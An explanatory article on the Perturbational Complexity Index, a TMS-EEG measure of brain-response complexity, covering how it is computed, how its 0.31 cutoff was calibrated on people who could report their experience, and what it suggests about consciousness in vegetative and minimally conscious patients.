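# Marcello Massimini's clinical use of the Perturbational Complexity Index in unresponsive and minimally conscious patients

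## Unresponsive patients and how PCI is measured

The Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Researchers in Milan, Liège and Madison, Wisconsin, developed it for patients who have survived a severe brain injury and lie awake with open eyes, but do nothing from which a doctor could tell whether they are conscious. "Conscious" in this literature means having any experience, such as feeling pain, hearing a voice or dreaming. The measurement does not require the patient to hear, understand or do anything.

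### What the bedside examination can miss

Many of these patients start out in coma, with their eyes closed, and cannot be woken. Some then pass into the vegetative state (VS), in which their eyes open but examiners see only reflexes. Many papers call this condition unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, a name that describes the behaviour and leaves open whether the patient is aware. Others reach the minimally conscious state (MCS), in which they show small, inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or sometimes obeying a simple request. MCS patients cannot communicate reliably. Once they can, clinicians say they have emerged from MCS.

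The standard way to tell VS from MCS is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a bedside examination of 23 items in six subscales: auditory, visual, motor, oromotor, communication and arousal. The examiner applies set stimuli and notes the best response on each subscale. The lowest item on each is a reflex, and the highest requires thought. A single examination is not enough. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, examined each of their Moscow patients five times over two or three days and kept the best diagnosis. The diagnosis matters because the severity of the condition predicts recovery and some brain-stimulation treatments work better in MCS.

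Even a careful examination can fail at any point between the stimulus and the movement. A deaf patient doesn't hear the instruction, and a patient with aphasia may hear "squeeze my hand" without understanding it. Damage to the motor pathways, or muscle weakness after weeks in intensive care, can leave a patient who understands unable to squeeze. Frontal injuries may take away the attention needed to hold an instruction in mind, or the drive to act on it, so that a patient who could move doesn't. Arousal also varies through the day, so an examiner will see less at some hours than at others. An examiner can also mistake a reflex for a deliberate movement. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Milan group, gives damage to sensory and motor pathways as the reason the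 CRS-R may underestimate a patient's capacity for consciousness.

Nobody knows exactly how many patients the examination misjudges. The usual estimate comes from task-based tests, in which a doctor asks the patient to imagine, say, moving a hand, and looks for a matching change in a brain scan or an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of between 15% and 25% for the share of patients with no behavioural response who pass such a test. Clinicians have mostly called this cognitive motor dissociation, but the expert panel in *Consensus on covert awareness* preferred "covert awareness".

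That range could be too high or too low, so one in five is a reasonable but uncertain working estimate. Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt ten published EEG analyses for command-following and ran them on hospital recordings made when nobody had given the patient a command. Three of the ten still classified 14% to 23% of patients as positive, which is about the size of the effect they are supposed to detect. The other seven stayed at 6.9% or below. Some patients reported as "covertly conscious" may therefore be false positives. The tests also miss conscious patients who can't hear, understand or remember the request, or who don't want to comply.

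### Why perturb the cortex

Marcello Massimini's group developed PCI. Massimini is a physician and has been full professor of human physiology at the University of Milan since 2016. His curriculum vitae (Massimini, 2022) also lists earlier research in Wisconsin and Liège and, from 2018, the post of scientific coordinator for severe brain injury at the Fondazione Don Gnocchi in Milan.

In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, the paper that introduced PCI, Casali and colleagues (2013) argue that every experience is both differentiated, with features that distinguish it from a vast number of others, and integrated, so that it cannot be divided into independent parts. They suppose that the underlying brain activity must have both properties, with many specialised areas of cortex each doing something different while influencing one another.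 The inspiration is integrated information theory, a much disputed proposal by their co-author Giulio Tononi that ties consciousness to the information a system generates as a whole, over and above its parts.

If that is right, a conscious brain's response to a perturbation should be both widespread and varied. Integration has been lost if the response stays at the stimulated site, and differentiation has been lost if it spreads over the whole cortex as one uniform wave, however large the response looks.

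Sleep shows the first kind of failure clearly. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which the cortex under the pulse responded more strongly in deep sleep than in waking, but the activity died out without spreading. In waking, the weaker first response set off a series of waves that reached distant areas. The paper's explanation is that neurons in deep sleep tend to fall silent briefly after firing, which breaks the chain of cause and effect. In slices of cortex kept alive in a dish, chemicals that promote wakefulness raised the complexity of the response, whereas kainate, a drug that merely makes neurons more excitable, did not raise it significantly. Both findings indicate that PCI measures something other than how excitable the tissue is.

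Without stimulation, complexity in the EEG can also come from muscle activity, random noise, or the summed output of many brain areas acting independently. PCI averages the EEG over repeated pulses, which keeps only the activity the pulses caused.

### From the pulse to a table of 0s and 1s

The technique is transcranial magnetic stimulation combined with EEG (TMS-EEG). The stimulator drives a current of about 5,000 amperes through a hand-held coil for a few hundred microseconds (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). The magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain, which makes neurons fire. The magnetic field fades quickly with depth, so the pulse acts mainly on the surface of the cortex.

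Before the measurement, the patient has an MRI scan. The operator loads it into a navigation system that tracks the coil and the head, then picks targets in the upper frontal and parietal cortex on both sides, about a centimetre from the midline to avoid the scalp muscles. The targets must be intact tissue, because a pulse over a lesion may produce no response even if the patient is conscious, and the operator could mistake this for unconsciousness.

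The patient wears a cap with 60 electrodes, and earphones that play continuous noise to mask the click the coil makes with each pulse. Without the noise, the recording would mix the brain's response to the magnetic field with its response to the sound. In the current Milan procedure, the operator watches the average response to the first 20 pulses and shifts or turns the coil until the nearest electrode shows a swing of more than 10 microvolts within 50 milliseconds. The operator then delivers about 200 pulses at each site. The Moscow team spaced its pulses a little over two seconds apart, so each site took about seven minutes. Someone has to keep the patient awake throughout the session, which took the Moscow team up to three hours, including fitting the cap.

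The analysts discard stretches spoiled by blinks and muscle twitches, then average the responses so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out. Each electrode picks up currents from many parts of the brain, so they use a model of the head to estimate which currents on the cortical surface most likely produced the scalp voltages. For each of these cortical sources, they test whether the current at each moment after the pulse differs significantly from the same source's activity before it. They record a 1 for a significant difference and a 0 otherwise, in a table with a row for each source and a column for each moment from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

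### Compressing the table

PCI measures how hard this table is to compress, using the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. The algorithm reads a string of symbols from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece ends at the first symbol that makes it different from any earlier sequence in the string. The number of pieces is the complexity, *c*.

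Two strings of sixteen symbols, each with eight 1s, show the difference:

- 0101010101010101 splits into 0 | 1 | 01010101010101. After the first two symbols the rest is one long copy, so *c* = 3.
- 0100111010001011 splits into 0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 101 | 000 | 1011. Nothing lets the algorithm copy for long, so *c* = 7.

The raw count will not do as an index, since a bigger table yields more pieces, and so does one with a more even mix of 0s and 1s. Casali and colleagues therefore normalise it:

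PCI = *c* · log₂(*L*) / (*L* · *H*)

Here *L* is the number of cells in the table and *H* is the source entropy, which depends only on the share *p* of cells that hold a 1:

*H* = −*p* · log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)

PCI is the number of pieces the actual string splits into, divided by the number expected from a random string of the same length and share of 1s. For a long string, that expected number is about *L* · *H* / log₂(*L*). Suppose a table has 262,144 cells (2 to the power of 18) and a tenth of them are active. Then *H* is 0.469, and a random table would give about 6,830 pieces. A brain response that splits into 3,415 pieces scores 0.5, and one that splits into 1,640 scores 0.24. The ratio only makes sense for long strings; the sixteen-symbol examples would score 0.75 and 1.75.

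Dividing by *H* can inflate the score when the pulse evokes almost no response. The table is then almost all 0s, so *H* is close to zero, and the few 1s are chance results, scattered without a pattern and therefore hard to compress. An unresponsive patch of cortex could score near 1. To prevent this, Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to 0 whenever the source entropy is 0.08 or less. That corresponds to about one active cell in a hundred, a share that chance alone could produce at the 1% level of significance. A score of 0 therefore means that the pulse evoked no detectable response, rather than a simple one.

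Each stimulated site gives its own PCI value. The Milan group uses each patient's highest value, PCImax, reasoning that a low value may only reflect a poor choice of site, while a high value is unlikely to occur by chance.

A later variant, PCI-ST, compares how often the main components of the scalp signal switch between states before and after the pulse, without estimating cortical sources. In 108 healthy people, it distinguished waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia as well as the original did. Each recording took under a second to compute, compared with four or five minutes for the original.

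### The first results

Casali and colleagues applied the index to 208 recordings from 52 people, partly data from their own earlier experiments.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (NREM) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| VS | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
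| MCS | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from MCS | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The stronger evidence comes from healthy volunteers, whose waking and unconscious values did not overlap. In awake volunteers, neither the site nor the strength of the pulse significantly changed the score. One volunteer's recordings show two ways a response can score low. This person scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. When the experimenters nearly doubled the pulse's strength, a large slow wave spread over the cortex, but the score was still only 0.23. Measuring only how far the activity spread would have been very misleading in this case. Under light propofol sedation, when volunteers responded only to a loud call or a nudge, scores fell between the waking and unconscious values, from 0.34 to 0.42.

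The evidence from patients is weaker. The two locked-in patients, who were fully conscious but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, scored like healthy people, which is evidence that paralysis does not lower the index. But the highest VS value and the lowest MCS value differ by only 0.01, with six patients in each group. A more serious problem is that the VS patients were classed as unconscious because of their behaviour, whose reliability as a sign of consciousness is in doubt. If one of them had scored 0.50, nobody could have said whether the index or the diagnosis was wrong.

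Casali and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating. They asked for a larger, independent group of MCS patients and for tests on people who are conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, as in dreams or under ketamine. They already had one such case, a sleeper who scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues did both in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They set a cutoff of 0.31 using people who could report their experience, then applied it to patients who could not.

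## Setting the threshold on 150 people who could report

The patients who need PCI cannot say whether they are conscious, so researchers cannot check the test by asking them. Casarotto and colleagues therefore set their cutoff using only people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious.

Setting the threshold on people who could report keeps the bedside diagnosis out of the calibration. If VS patients had been used as examples of unconscious people, any who were actually conscious would have raised the threshold, and the test would have repeated the mistakes it was supposed to correct.

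### Who was in the benchmark

The benchmark population consisted of 102 healthy people and 48 patients with brain injuries who could communicate. Sinitsyn and colleagues list the unconscious conditions as deep (NREM) sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon, and the conscious conditions as wakefulness, dreaming sleep and anaesthesia with ketamine.

People were labelled conscious or unconscious by what they reported, not by the state they were in. NREM sleepers, for example, counted as unconscious only if they reported no experience on waking. This matters because people woken from NREM sleep describe something dream-like more than half the time, and say there was definitely nothing only about a third of the time.

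The Milan group later tested PCI-ST on a dataset that draws on the same studies, which gives an idea of the proportions. Of its 108 healthy volunteers, 103 were recorded while awake and 37 while unconscious (19 in NREM sleep and six each under midazolam, xenon and propofol). Thirty-two were recorded in both states. A thick skull or unusual anatomy can't explain their low scores while unconscious, because they scored high while awake.

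All 48 brain-injured people in the benchmark were conscious, so it included nobody who was both brain-injured and unconscious. This gap matters when the cutoff is applied to patients.

### From a curve to a cutoff

Any cutoff can misclassify conscious people as unconscious, or unconscious people as conscious. Sensitivity is the share of conscious people who score above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of unconscious people who score at or below it. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off with a point for every possible cutoff. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, and the horizontal axis shows the share of unconscious people misclassified as conscious. The best cutoff is usually the one whose point lies nearest the top left corner, where both errors are zero.

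In a small experiment with three anaesthetics, described below, for example, the highest score among the 12 volunteers who reported no experience was 0.30, and the lowest among the six who reported dreams was 0.35. Any cutoff from 0.30 to just under 0.35 therefore separates the two groups without error. A cutoff of 0.25 would wrongly classify at least one of the 12 as having had an experience, and 0.40 would miss at least one dreamer.

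In the full benchmark, ROC analysis gave a cutoff of 0.31, written PCI*, with 100% sensitivity and specificity. Everyone who reported being conscious scored above the cutoff, and everyone who reported no experience scored at or below it.

When two groups' scores don't overlap, the threshold can go anywhere in the gap between them. The value 0.31 was also the highest that Casali and colleagues had found in sleeping or anaesthetised volunteers in 2013, so the threshold sits at the low edge of the gap, and a patient with a borderline score is classed as conscious. That seems right if missing a conscious patient is the worse mistake. But it also means that a score of 0.32 deserves much less confidence than one of 0.50, although both are above the threshold.

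The index separates single recordings slightly less cleanly than it separates people. Across the 382 recordings in the PCI-ST dataset, the original index had an area under the ROC curve of 0.995. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen conscious recording scores higher than a randomly chosen unconscious one, so the unconscious recording scored higher in about one pair in 200. The perfect separation of people is probably due to PCImax, which ignores each person's lower-scoring sites.

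### People who dream without responding

The benchmark included people who were dreaming or under ketamine, who do not respond but report afterwards that they were having experiences. Researchers call this disconnected consciousness, and it is the closest that healthy people come to the condition the test is meant to detect in VS patients. Including these people made it possible to distinguish a measure of consciousness from a measure of responsiveness. If the benchmark had compared only waking people with people in dreamless sleep or under propofol, PCI's perfect score could have reflected responsiveness alone, because only the waking group could respond.

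The ketamine evidence comes from *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015). The researchers randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to one of the three drugs. They measured each person awake, gave the drug until the person stopped reacting to any outside stimulus, and repeated the measurement with the same settings. A few minutes after the volunteers recovered, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

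| Drug (six people each) | PCI awake: mean (range) | PCI unresponsive: mean (range) | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | No experience |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | No experience; one vague impression |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

Under propofol, the response stayed near the coil, and its total extent in space and time fell to about a third of the waking level. Under xenon, the response was stronger than in waking, but it spread from one fixed point as a single slow wave. Under ketamine, the response was fast and shifting, and its peak moved between distant areas much as it does when people are awake. A score based only on the size of the response would have been higher for the volunteers on xenon than for those who dreamed on ketamine.

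The ketamine result is also evidence against the idea that PCI tracks contact with the surroundings. Propofol and ketamine both suppress the P3b, a late brain wave that sounds can evoke, and weaken the functional connections from the front of the brain to the back. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that those measures reflect attention to the environment or executive functions, while PCI reflects the capacity for experience itself. PCI also can't simply be tracking how easily someone can be woken, since the ketamine volunteers were unrousable.

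The experiment's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of having an experience, because everybody on ketamine dreamed and nobody on propofol or xenon reported an experience. More volunteers would not fix this. Ketamine does not strengthen inhibition between neurons as propofol does, or open potassium channels as xenon does, and it raises acetylcholine, a chemical that is also plentiful in waking. Any of these differences might keep the brain's response complex whether or not the person is dreaming. REM sleep provides some help because the response resembles the one under ketamine without any drug, but acetylcholine is high in REM sleep too. A cleaner test would compare people in the same state and on the same dose who differed in whether they had experiences.

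### How much 150 people can prove

A test that makes no errors in a finite sample can still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent people is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

For all 150 people the limit is 2%, which sounds very reassuring. But that figure mixes the two kinds of error, and the numbers behind each are smaller:

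- With 48 conscious brain-injured patients, as many as 6% of such patients could score 0.31 or less.
- With 37 unconscious volunteers, the number in the PCI-ST dataset, as many as 8% of unconscious people could score above 0.31.
- With six people on a drug, the shortcut is too crude, and the exact formula gives a limit of 39%.

The specificity figure is therefore the weaker of the two, and it is the one that matters when a silent patient scores high.

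These limits are also valid only if the cutoff was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Casarotto and colleagues chose it using the same 150 people on whom they scored it, which inflates any test's measured accuracy. The effect is probably small here because they fitted only one number, to groups that did not overlap, which leaves much less room for overfitting than a model with dozens of adjustable parameters. The proper check would still be to apply the 0.31 cutoff unchanged to a new group of people who can report, and measuring more patients who cannot report would not replace it.

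The six ketamine volunteers provide something fairly close to an independent test, because Casali and colleagues had already published the figure of 0.31. All six scored above it. Six is a small number, but they could easily have scored below it.

Later papers on other measures of consciousness are not all independent support, because some reuse the same people. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), for example, uses recordings and reports from 15 volunteers in this line of anaesthesia experiments, five per drug. If some of those reports were wrong, a new measure that agreed with PCI would repeat the error.

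### When the report is wrong

Setting the threshold this way assumes that people accurately report their experiences on waking, but they could have forgotten an experience or made one up.

Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 people given propofol or xenon forgot their dreams, since they were healthy volunteers with no memory problems who had received a single drug and answered questions within minutes. They also doubt that the six volunteers given ketamine invented their dreams, because their reports were long, emotional and structured as stories, and the volunteers confirmed them an hour later. Four of the six hallucinated as they came round, but they could tell that phase, in which the room looked distorted, from the earlier dream, which had nothing to do with the room.

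The answer about invention is convincing, but the one about forgetting is weaker, because a good memory in ordinary life doesn't guarantee that the brain can store anything under an anaesthetic. Doctors often give midazolam before unpleasant procedures partly because it stops patients from remembering them. One xenon volunteer had the impression of feeling something just before waking, but could not recall what. When researchers abruptly woke people from sleep, propofol or dexmedetomidine (another sedative) and interviewed them immediately, most of those who had been unresponsive described some experience. The anaesthetic doses in those experiments were only enough to stop people responding, so the deeper anaesthesia in the benchmark may well have abolished experience more reliably. Still, unresponsiveness under propofol clearly does not establish unconsciousness.

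If three of the propofol volunteers had been dreaming and forgot it, their low scores would count as missed cases of consciousness, and sensitivity would drop below 100%. Specificity would stay at 100%, though based on three fewer people, because everyone still in the unconscious group would have a low score. The possibility of forgetting is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a low score proves unconsciousness than to doubt a high score.

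Timing adds a smaller uncertainty. A report on waking covers the whole period of unresponsiveness, but the pulses at one site take only a few minutes, so a volunteer might have dreamed only before or after the recording. Such a mismatch is less likely for the ketamine dreams, which seemed to last a long time, than for a brief dream in natural sleep.

### What PCI means for integrated information theory

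Integrated information theory inspired PCI, but the cutoff does not depend on the theory. It comes from comparing PCI scores with people's reports, and someone who rejects the theory can still accept that comparison. They would, however, have one less reason to expect the same relation between scores and consciousness in people who cannot report.

PCI's success gives the theory some support, because the prediction came before the experiments and covered both the local response under propofol and the uniform wave under xenon. Sarasso and colleagues, who include Tononi, present their results as confirming that anaesthetics remove consciousness by reducing complexity.

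Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, agree that the results are encouraging, and doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without some version of the theory. But they distinguish a weak version, which says that integration and differentiation in brain activity help to explain consciousness in particular experimental settings, from a strong version, which identifies experience in any physical system with mathematical quantities the theory defines, such as Φ (phi), the total amount of integrated information in the system's structure of causes and effects. PCI supports the weak version well. It is not a strong test of the other, because the same results fit the weak version equally well and arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory. In that rival theory, a brain state becomes conscious when a widespread network makes its content available to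 many brain processes at once.

PCI does not measure Φ, even roughly. Barrett and colleagues object when Tononi and others describe such measures as approximations. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because both give a definite answer and physicists can calculate how much the answers may differ. That can't be done for Φ in a brain. Its formula needs the probability of the system's next state given only its present one, but in the usual models of brain activity the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula has no unique answer. PCI is a proxy for Φ as national income is for living standards. It is informative, but no equation links the two. Such measures reflect at most information and integration, two of the six properties that integrated information theory considers essential to experience.

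Another reason for caution is that several proposed stand-ins for Φ, computed on the same simple simulated models, often moved in opposite directions as one setting changed. PCI has done better than the other proxies, and some work on small networks of logic gates relates it to an earlier version of Φ. No such link exists for a realistic model of a whole brain.

Testing the strong theory requires a prediction that its rivals do not share. One candidate is its claim that inactive neurons can contribute to an experience. Comparing PCI in waking and anaesthetised people does not isolate that claim, because activity and complexity change together.

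## Applying the threshold to 81 patients

Casarotto and colleagues next applied the cutoff of 0.31 to 81 patients who could not communicate, 38 in MCS and 43 in VS. The MCS patients provided a check on the test, because they had shown signs of awareness and a good test should classify them as conscious. Nobody knew whether the VS patients were conscious.

The diagnoses came from repeated bedside examinations. Twenty-eight of the patients also appear in the Milan group's 2024 paper on MCS, in which Casarotto and colleagues describe four CRS-R examinations, one every other day for a week. Sinitsyn and colleagues report that operators stimulated three or more sites in about 71% of the patients. The other patients had fewer chances to produce a high value, so their PCImax is more likely to be too low.

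### The MCS patients and their resting EEG

PCImax was above 0.31 in 36 of the 38 MCS patients, a sensitivity of 94.7%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 99%, so the test might miss anywhere from about 1% to 18% of MCS patients. The two low scores may be accurate, because awareness fluctuates in MCS and a patient who followed a moving object one day could have been unconscious during a recording a few days later.

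PCI is much less useful for ranking patients within MCS. Clinicians distinguish MCS+ patients, who show some behavioural evidence of following commands, from MCS− patients, who show only simpler signs such as following an object with their eyes. In the 2024 paper, PCImax separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. PCImax also did not correlate with the total CRS-R score. MCS patients scored lower than healthy people, but an MCS patient with a PCImax of 0.50 is not necessarily more capable than one with 0.40.

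Hospitals can record a resting EEG far more cheaply, so PCI has to provide information that resting EEG does not. Slow delta waves, below four cycles a second, usually dominate the resting EEG in VS. Healthy people resting awake typically show a faster alpha rhythm at the back of the head, at 8 to 13 cycles a second, and this rhythm suggests consciousness even in an unresponsive patient. It is harder to know what to conclude when the alpha rhythm is missing.

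Casarotto and colleagues compared the two methods in 39 MCS patients and 39 healthy people. The resting EEG was mildly abnormal in 10 of the patients, moderately abnormal in 22 and severely abnormal in seven. All seven had more delta and less alpha activity than any of the healthy people, a pattern that doctors would normally associate with VS. Yet PCImax was above 0.31 in all 39 patients, and it did not differ significantly between the three EEG categories.

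The likely explanation is that injured tissue produces slow waves of its own. These waves are large and spread passively through the head to distant electrodes, so a few damaged patches can dominate the recording while the rest of the cortex works fairly normally. Averaging over many pulses cancels most of this activity. The epilepsy drug tiagabine produces a similar mismatch in adults without brain injury. It can fill a conscious person's EEG with slow waves, but PCI still stays above the cutoff.

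The perfect result in 2024 does not independently confirm the 94.7%, because 28 of the 40 patients recruited came from the 2016 study. The two MCS patients who scored low in 2016 are evidently not among the 39, at least not with those scores. The comparison does show that a conscious patient can have a high PCI despite a badly abnormal resting EEG, so PCI is most useful when the resting EEG is badly abnormal.

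### Three groups of VS patients

The VS patients' scores were much more varied.

| Group | PCImax | Patients | Response to the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-response | 0 | 13 (30%) | None detectable |
| Low-complexity | Above 0, up to 0.31 | 21 (49%) | Simple and stereotyped |
| High-complexity | Above 0.31 | 9 (21%) | Complex, in the range of conscious people |

The nine high scores are consistent with the earlier study by Casali and colleagues, in which all six VS patients scored 0.31 or less. If 21% of VS patients score high, about a quarter of random samples of six will include no high scorers.

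CRS-R scores did not differ significantly between the high-complexity and low-complexity groups, so a bedside examination could not have identified the nine patients whom PCI picked out.

The cause of injury mattered more. In the no-response group the most common cause was anoxia, a lack of oxygen to the brain, often because the heart has stopped. Anoxia can damage the cortex almost everywhere, whereas a blow to the head or a stroke often spares large areas. Operators aim at intact tissue, and severe anoxia may leave little of it.

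### How a working cortex can give a simple response

The 21 low-complexity patients are more puzzling, because their cortex did react to the pulse. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) traced this simple response to neurons falling silent for a few hundred milliseconds after firing, as they do in deep sleep. This silence is called an OFF-period.

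The researchers compared 16 low-complexity VS patients with 20 healthy people who were awake and eight who were in deep sleep. Scalp electrodes cannot record single neurons, so the researchers identified OFF-periods by a drop in EEG activity above 20 cycles a second. Recordings from inside the brains of sleeping people support this choice. The drop began about 103 milliseconds (VS patients) and 127 milliseconds (sleepers) after the pulse. It never occurred in the people who were awake. All 16 patients showed the drop at every site the team stimulated, whether or not slow waves were present just before the pulse.

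Next they measured how long the pulse influenced the cortex near the coil. While the influence lasts, the waves in the EEG rise and fall at the same moments after every pulse, and once it ends, their timing varies randomly from pulse to pulse. With the coil over the parietal cortex, the influence lasted about 167 milliseconds in the patients, 168 in the sleepers and 248 in the people who were awake.

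The researchers also calculated how PCI built up over time after the pulse. In healthy people who were awake, it kept rising until about 272 milliseconds, while in the patients it levelled off at about 197 milliseconds. It levelled off earlier in recordings where the OFF-period came earlier.

That correlation is limited evidence of cause, because all these measures come from the same EEG signal and a response that fades early will tend to lower them all. Better evidence comes from one patient whom the team followed from VS through MCS to recovery of communication. As the patient improved, the OFF-period shrank, the pulse's influence lasted longer, and PCI rose to the level seen in healthy, awake people. But this is only one case, and the first recording took place 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation, so traces of the drugs may have contributed to the low starting PCI.

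Injury could cause OFF-periods by cutting the white matter that carries excitation between cortical areas, damaging the brainstem systems that keep the cortex active, or shifting the balance between excitation and inhibition. In each case the neurons may be alive and connected but unable to keep exchanging signals. The condition is therefore reversible in principle, and a treatment that prevented OFF-periods might restore complexity, though not necessarily consciousness.

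### What the nine high scores mean

Casarotto and colleagues conclude that the high-complexity VS patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that they do not express in behaviour. Massimini put it more strongly in an interview, saying that "you can say with confidence" that such a patient is conscious.

The argument is an inference from people who can report to people who can't. In the benchmark, every person with a PCImax above 0.31 was conscious, including unresponsive dreamers and volunteers on ketamine. Almost all MCS patients also score above 0.31. Nine VS patients score in the same range, and the simplest explanation is that they are conscious too, but damage to their movement, hearing, language or drive hides it.

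The word "capacity" makes the published claim more cautious. The word could mean that the patient is having experiences now, or only that the patient's cortex is in a condition that could support them. The benchmark is evidence about experiences people actually had, so if it applies to VS patients at all, it supports the first reading. The main uncertainty is whether it applies to them.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the nine high scores. The benchmark had no false positives among 37 unconscious volunteers, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 8%. At that rate, 43 unconscious patients would produce three or four high scores on average, and nine or more only about six times in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that injured brains have the same false-positive rate as healthy ones.

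Results from healthy people may not hold for patients with brain injuries. In healthy people, sleep and anaesthesia change many things at once, so complexity may disappear together with something else that consciousness needs. An injury might destroy that other part of the system but leave a cortex whose areas still interact in complex ways. The patient would then score high without experiencing anything. Testing more healthy sleepers could not reveal this, because their brains are intact.

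We can't settle the matter from the count of nine either, because different combinations of covert consciousness and false positives would lead to similar counts. The table below shows some of these combinations, assuming that PCI detects 95% of conscious VS patients.

| VS patients who are conscious | False-positive rate | High scores expected among 43 | High scorers who are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
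| 20% | 0% | 8 | 100% |
| 20% | 8% | 11 | 75% |
| 10% | 8% | 7 | 57% |
| 0% | 21% | 9 | 0% |

The nine high scores are consistent with every row of the table. A doctor who accepts the first row should treat all nine patients as conscious, while one who accepts the last should consider the test worthless in VS. We need evidence about the test's false-positive rate in injured brains to choose between the rows.

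The 48 brain-injured people in the benchmark all scored above 0.31, which is good evidence that injury does not push a conscious person's score below the cutoff. The result in MCS patients supports the same conclusion. But neither group could have produced a false positive, because all 48 were conscious and the MCS patients presumably were too.

The other 34 VS patients are more relevant. If injury often made the cortex respond in a complex way without consciousness, high scores should have been common in VS, but almost four in five patients scored 0.31 or less. The OFF-periods also suggest that low scores have much the same cause in injured brains as in healthy ones, which is a reason to expect the scale to work in both. Neither point rules out that the nine high-scoring patients, a minority, are exceptions. Rosanova and colleagues chose their 16 patients for their low scores, so their results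 are not direct evidence about patients with high ones.

The ketamine experiment helps answer some versions of the objection. Ketamine disrupts much of the brain activity that normally accompanies attention to the surroundings, yet people given it still dream vividly, so losing that activity need not abolish experience. Someone who makes the objection should therefore say which other part of the system is missing, and why its loss removes experience while leaving the cortex's response complex. However, we know too little about consciousness to assume that no such part exists.

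Evidence from other measures of complexity is mixed. In *Complementary roles of neural synchrony*, Alnes (2021) studied EEG responses to sounds in the first days of coma. Alnes expected the complexity of the responses to reflect whether the patients were conscious. Complexity was sometimes high and sometimes low, and it did not predict the patients' outcome, but the synchrony of the responses did. This should make us wary of treating any complex EEG response as a sign of consciousness. It is weak evidence against PCI, because a sound passes through the ear and brainstem before it reaches the cortex, and the responses were analyzed differently.

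A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could recruit brain-injured people who can communicate, measure their PCI during dreamless sleep or surgical anaesthesia, and ask them on waking whether they had experienced anything. If those who reported nothing all scored 0.31 or less, that would provide the first good estimate of the false-positive rate in injured brains. If several of them scored 0.40 or more, that would seriously weaken the case that the nine patients were conscious. The test would leave out the most severely injured, who never regain the ability to report.

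Until then, a high score in a VS patient is weaker evidence than the benchmark's 100% specificity suggests, but it is strong enough that staff should act as if the patient can feel pain and hear what they say.

### What later recovery can prove

Sinitsyn and colleagues report that in the 2016 study, six of the eight high-complexity VS patients with known outcomes later reached MCS (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%). The Milan group describes high-complexity patients as more likely than other VS patients to eventually recover consciousness.

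A better recovery rate would be hard to explain if high scores were measurement noise, but it would not show that the patients were conscious on the day of the test. Two patients could both have a PCImax of 0.45. One is fully conscious but can't move, and her motor pathways heal over the following months. The other is unconscious, but his cortex is in good enough condition to recover. Six months later, both could follow a mirror with their eyes and be diagnosed with MCS. The score would have correctly predicted both recoveries, even though only one patient was conscious when tested.

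Another weakness of testing PCI against individual patients' outcomes is that supporters can explain any outcome. If a high scorer recovers, the test detected consciousness early. If a high scorer never recovers, the patient may still be conscious but unable to show it. If a low scorer recovers, consciousness returned after the recording, as it seems to have done in the patient whom Rosanova and colleagues followed. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they mean that no single outcome six months later could count against the claim that high scorers are conscious.

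Comparing groups is more informative, provided that they are otherwise alike. The no-response group is a poor comparison because many of its patients had anoxic injuries, which generally have a worse outlook than injuries from a blow to the head. The low-complexity group is a better comparison, but researchers would still need to match patients for cause, age and time since injury. Even a large difference after matching would be consistent with PCI measuring how well the cortex has survived.

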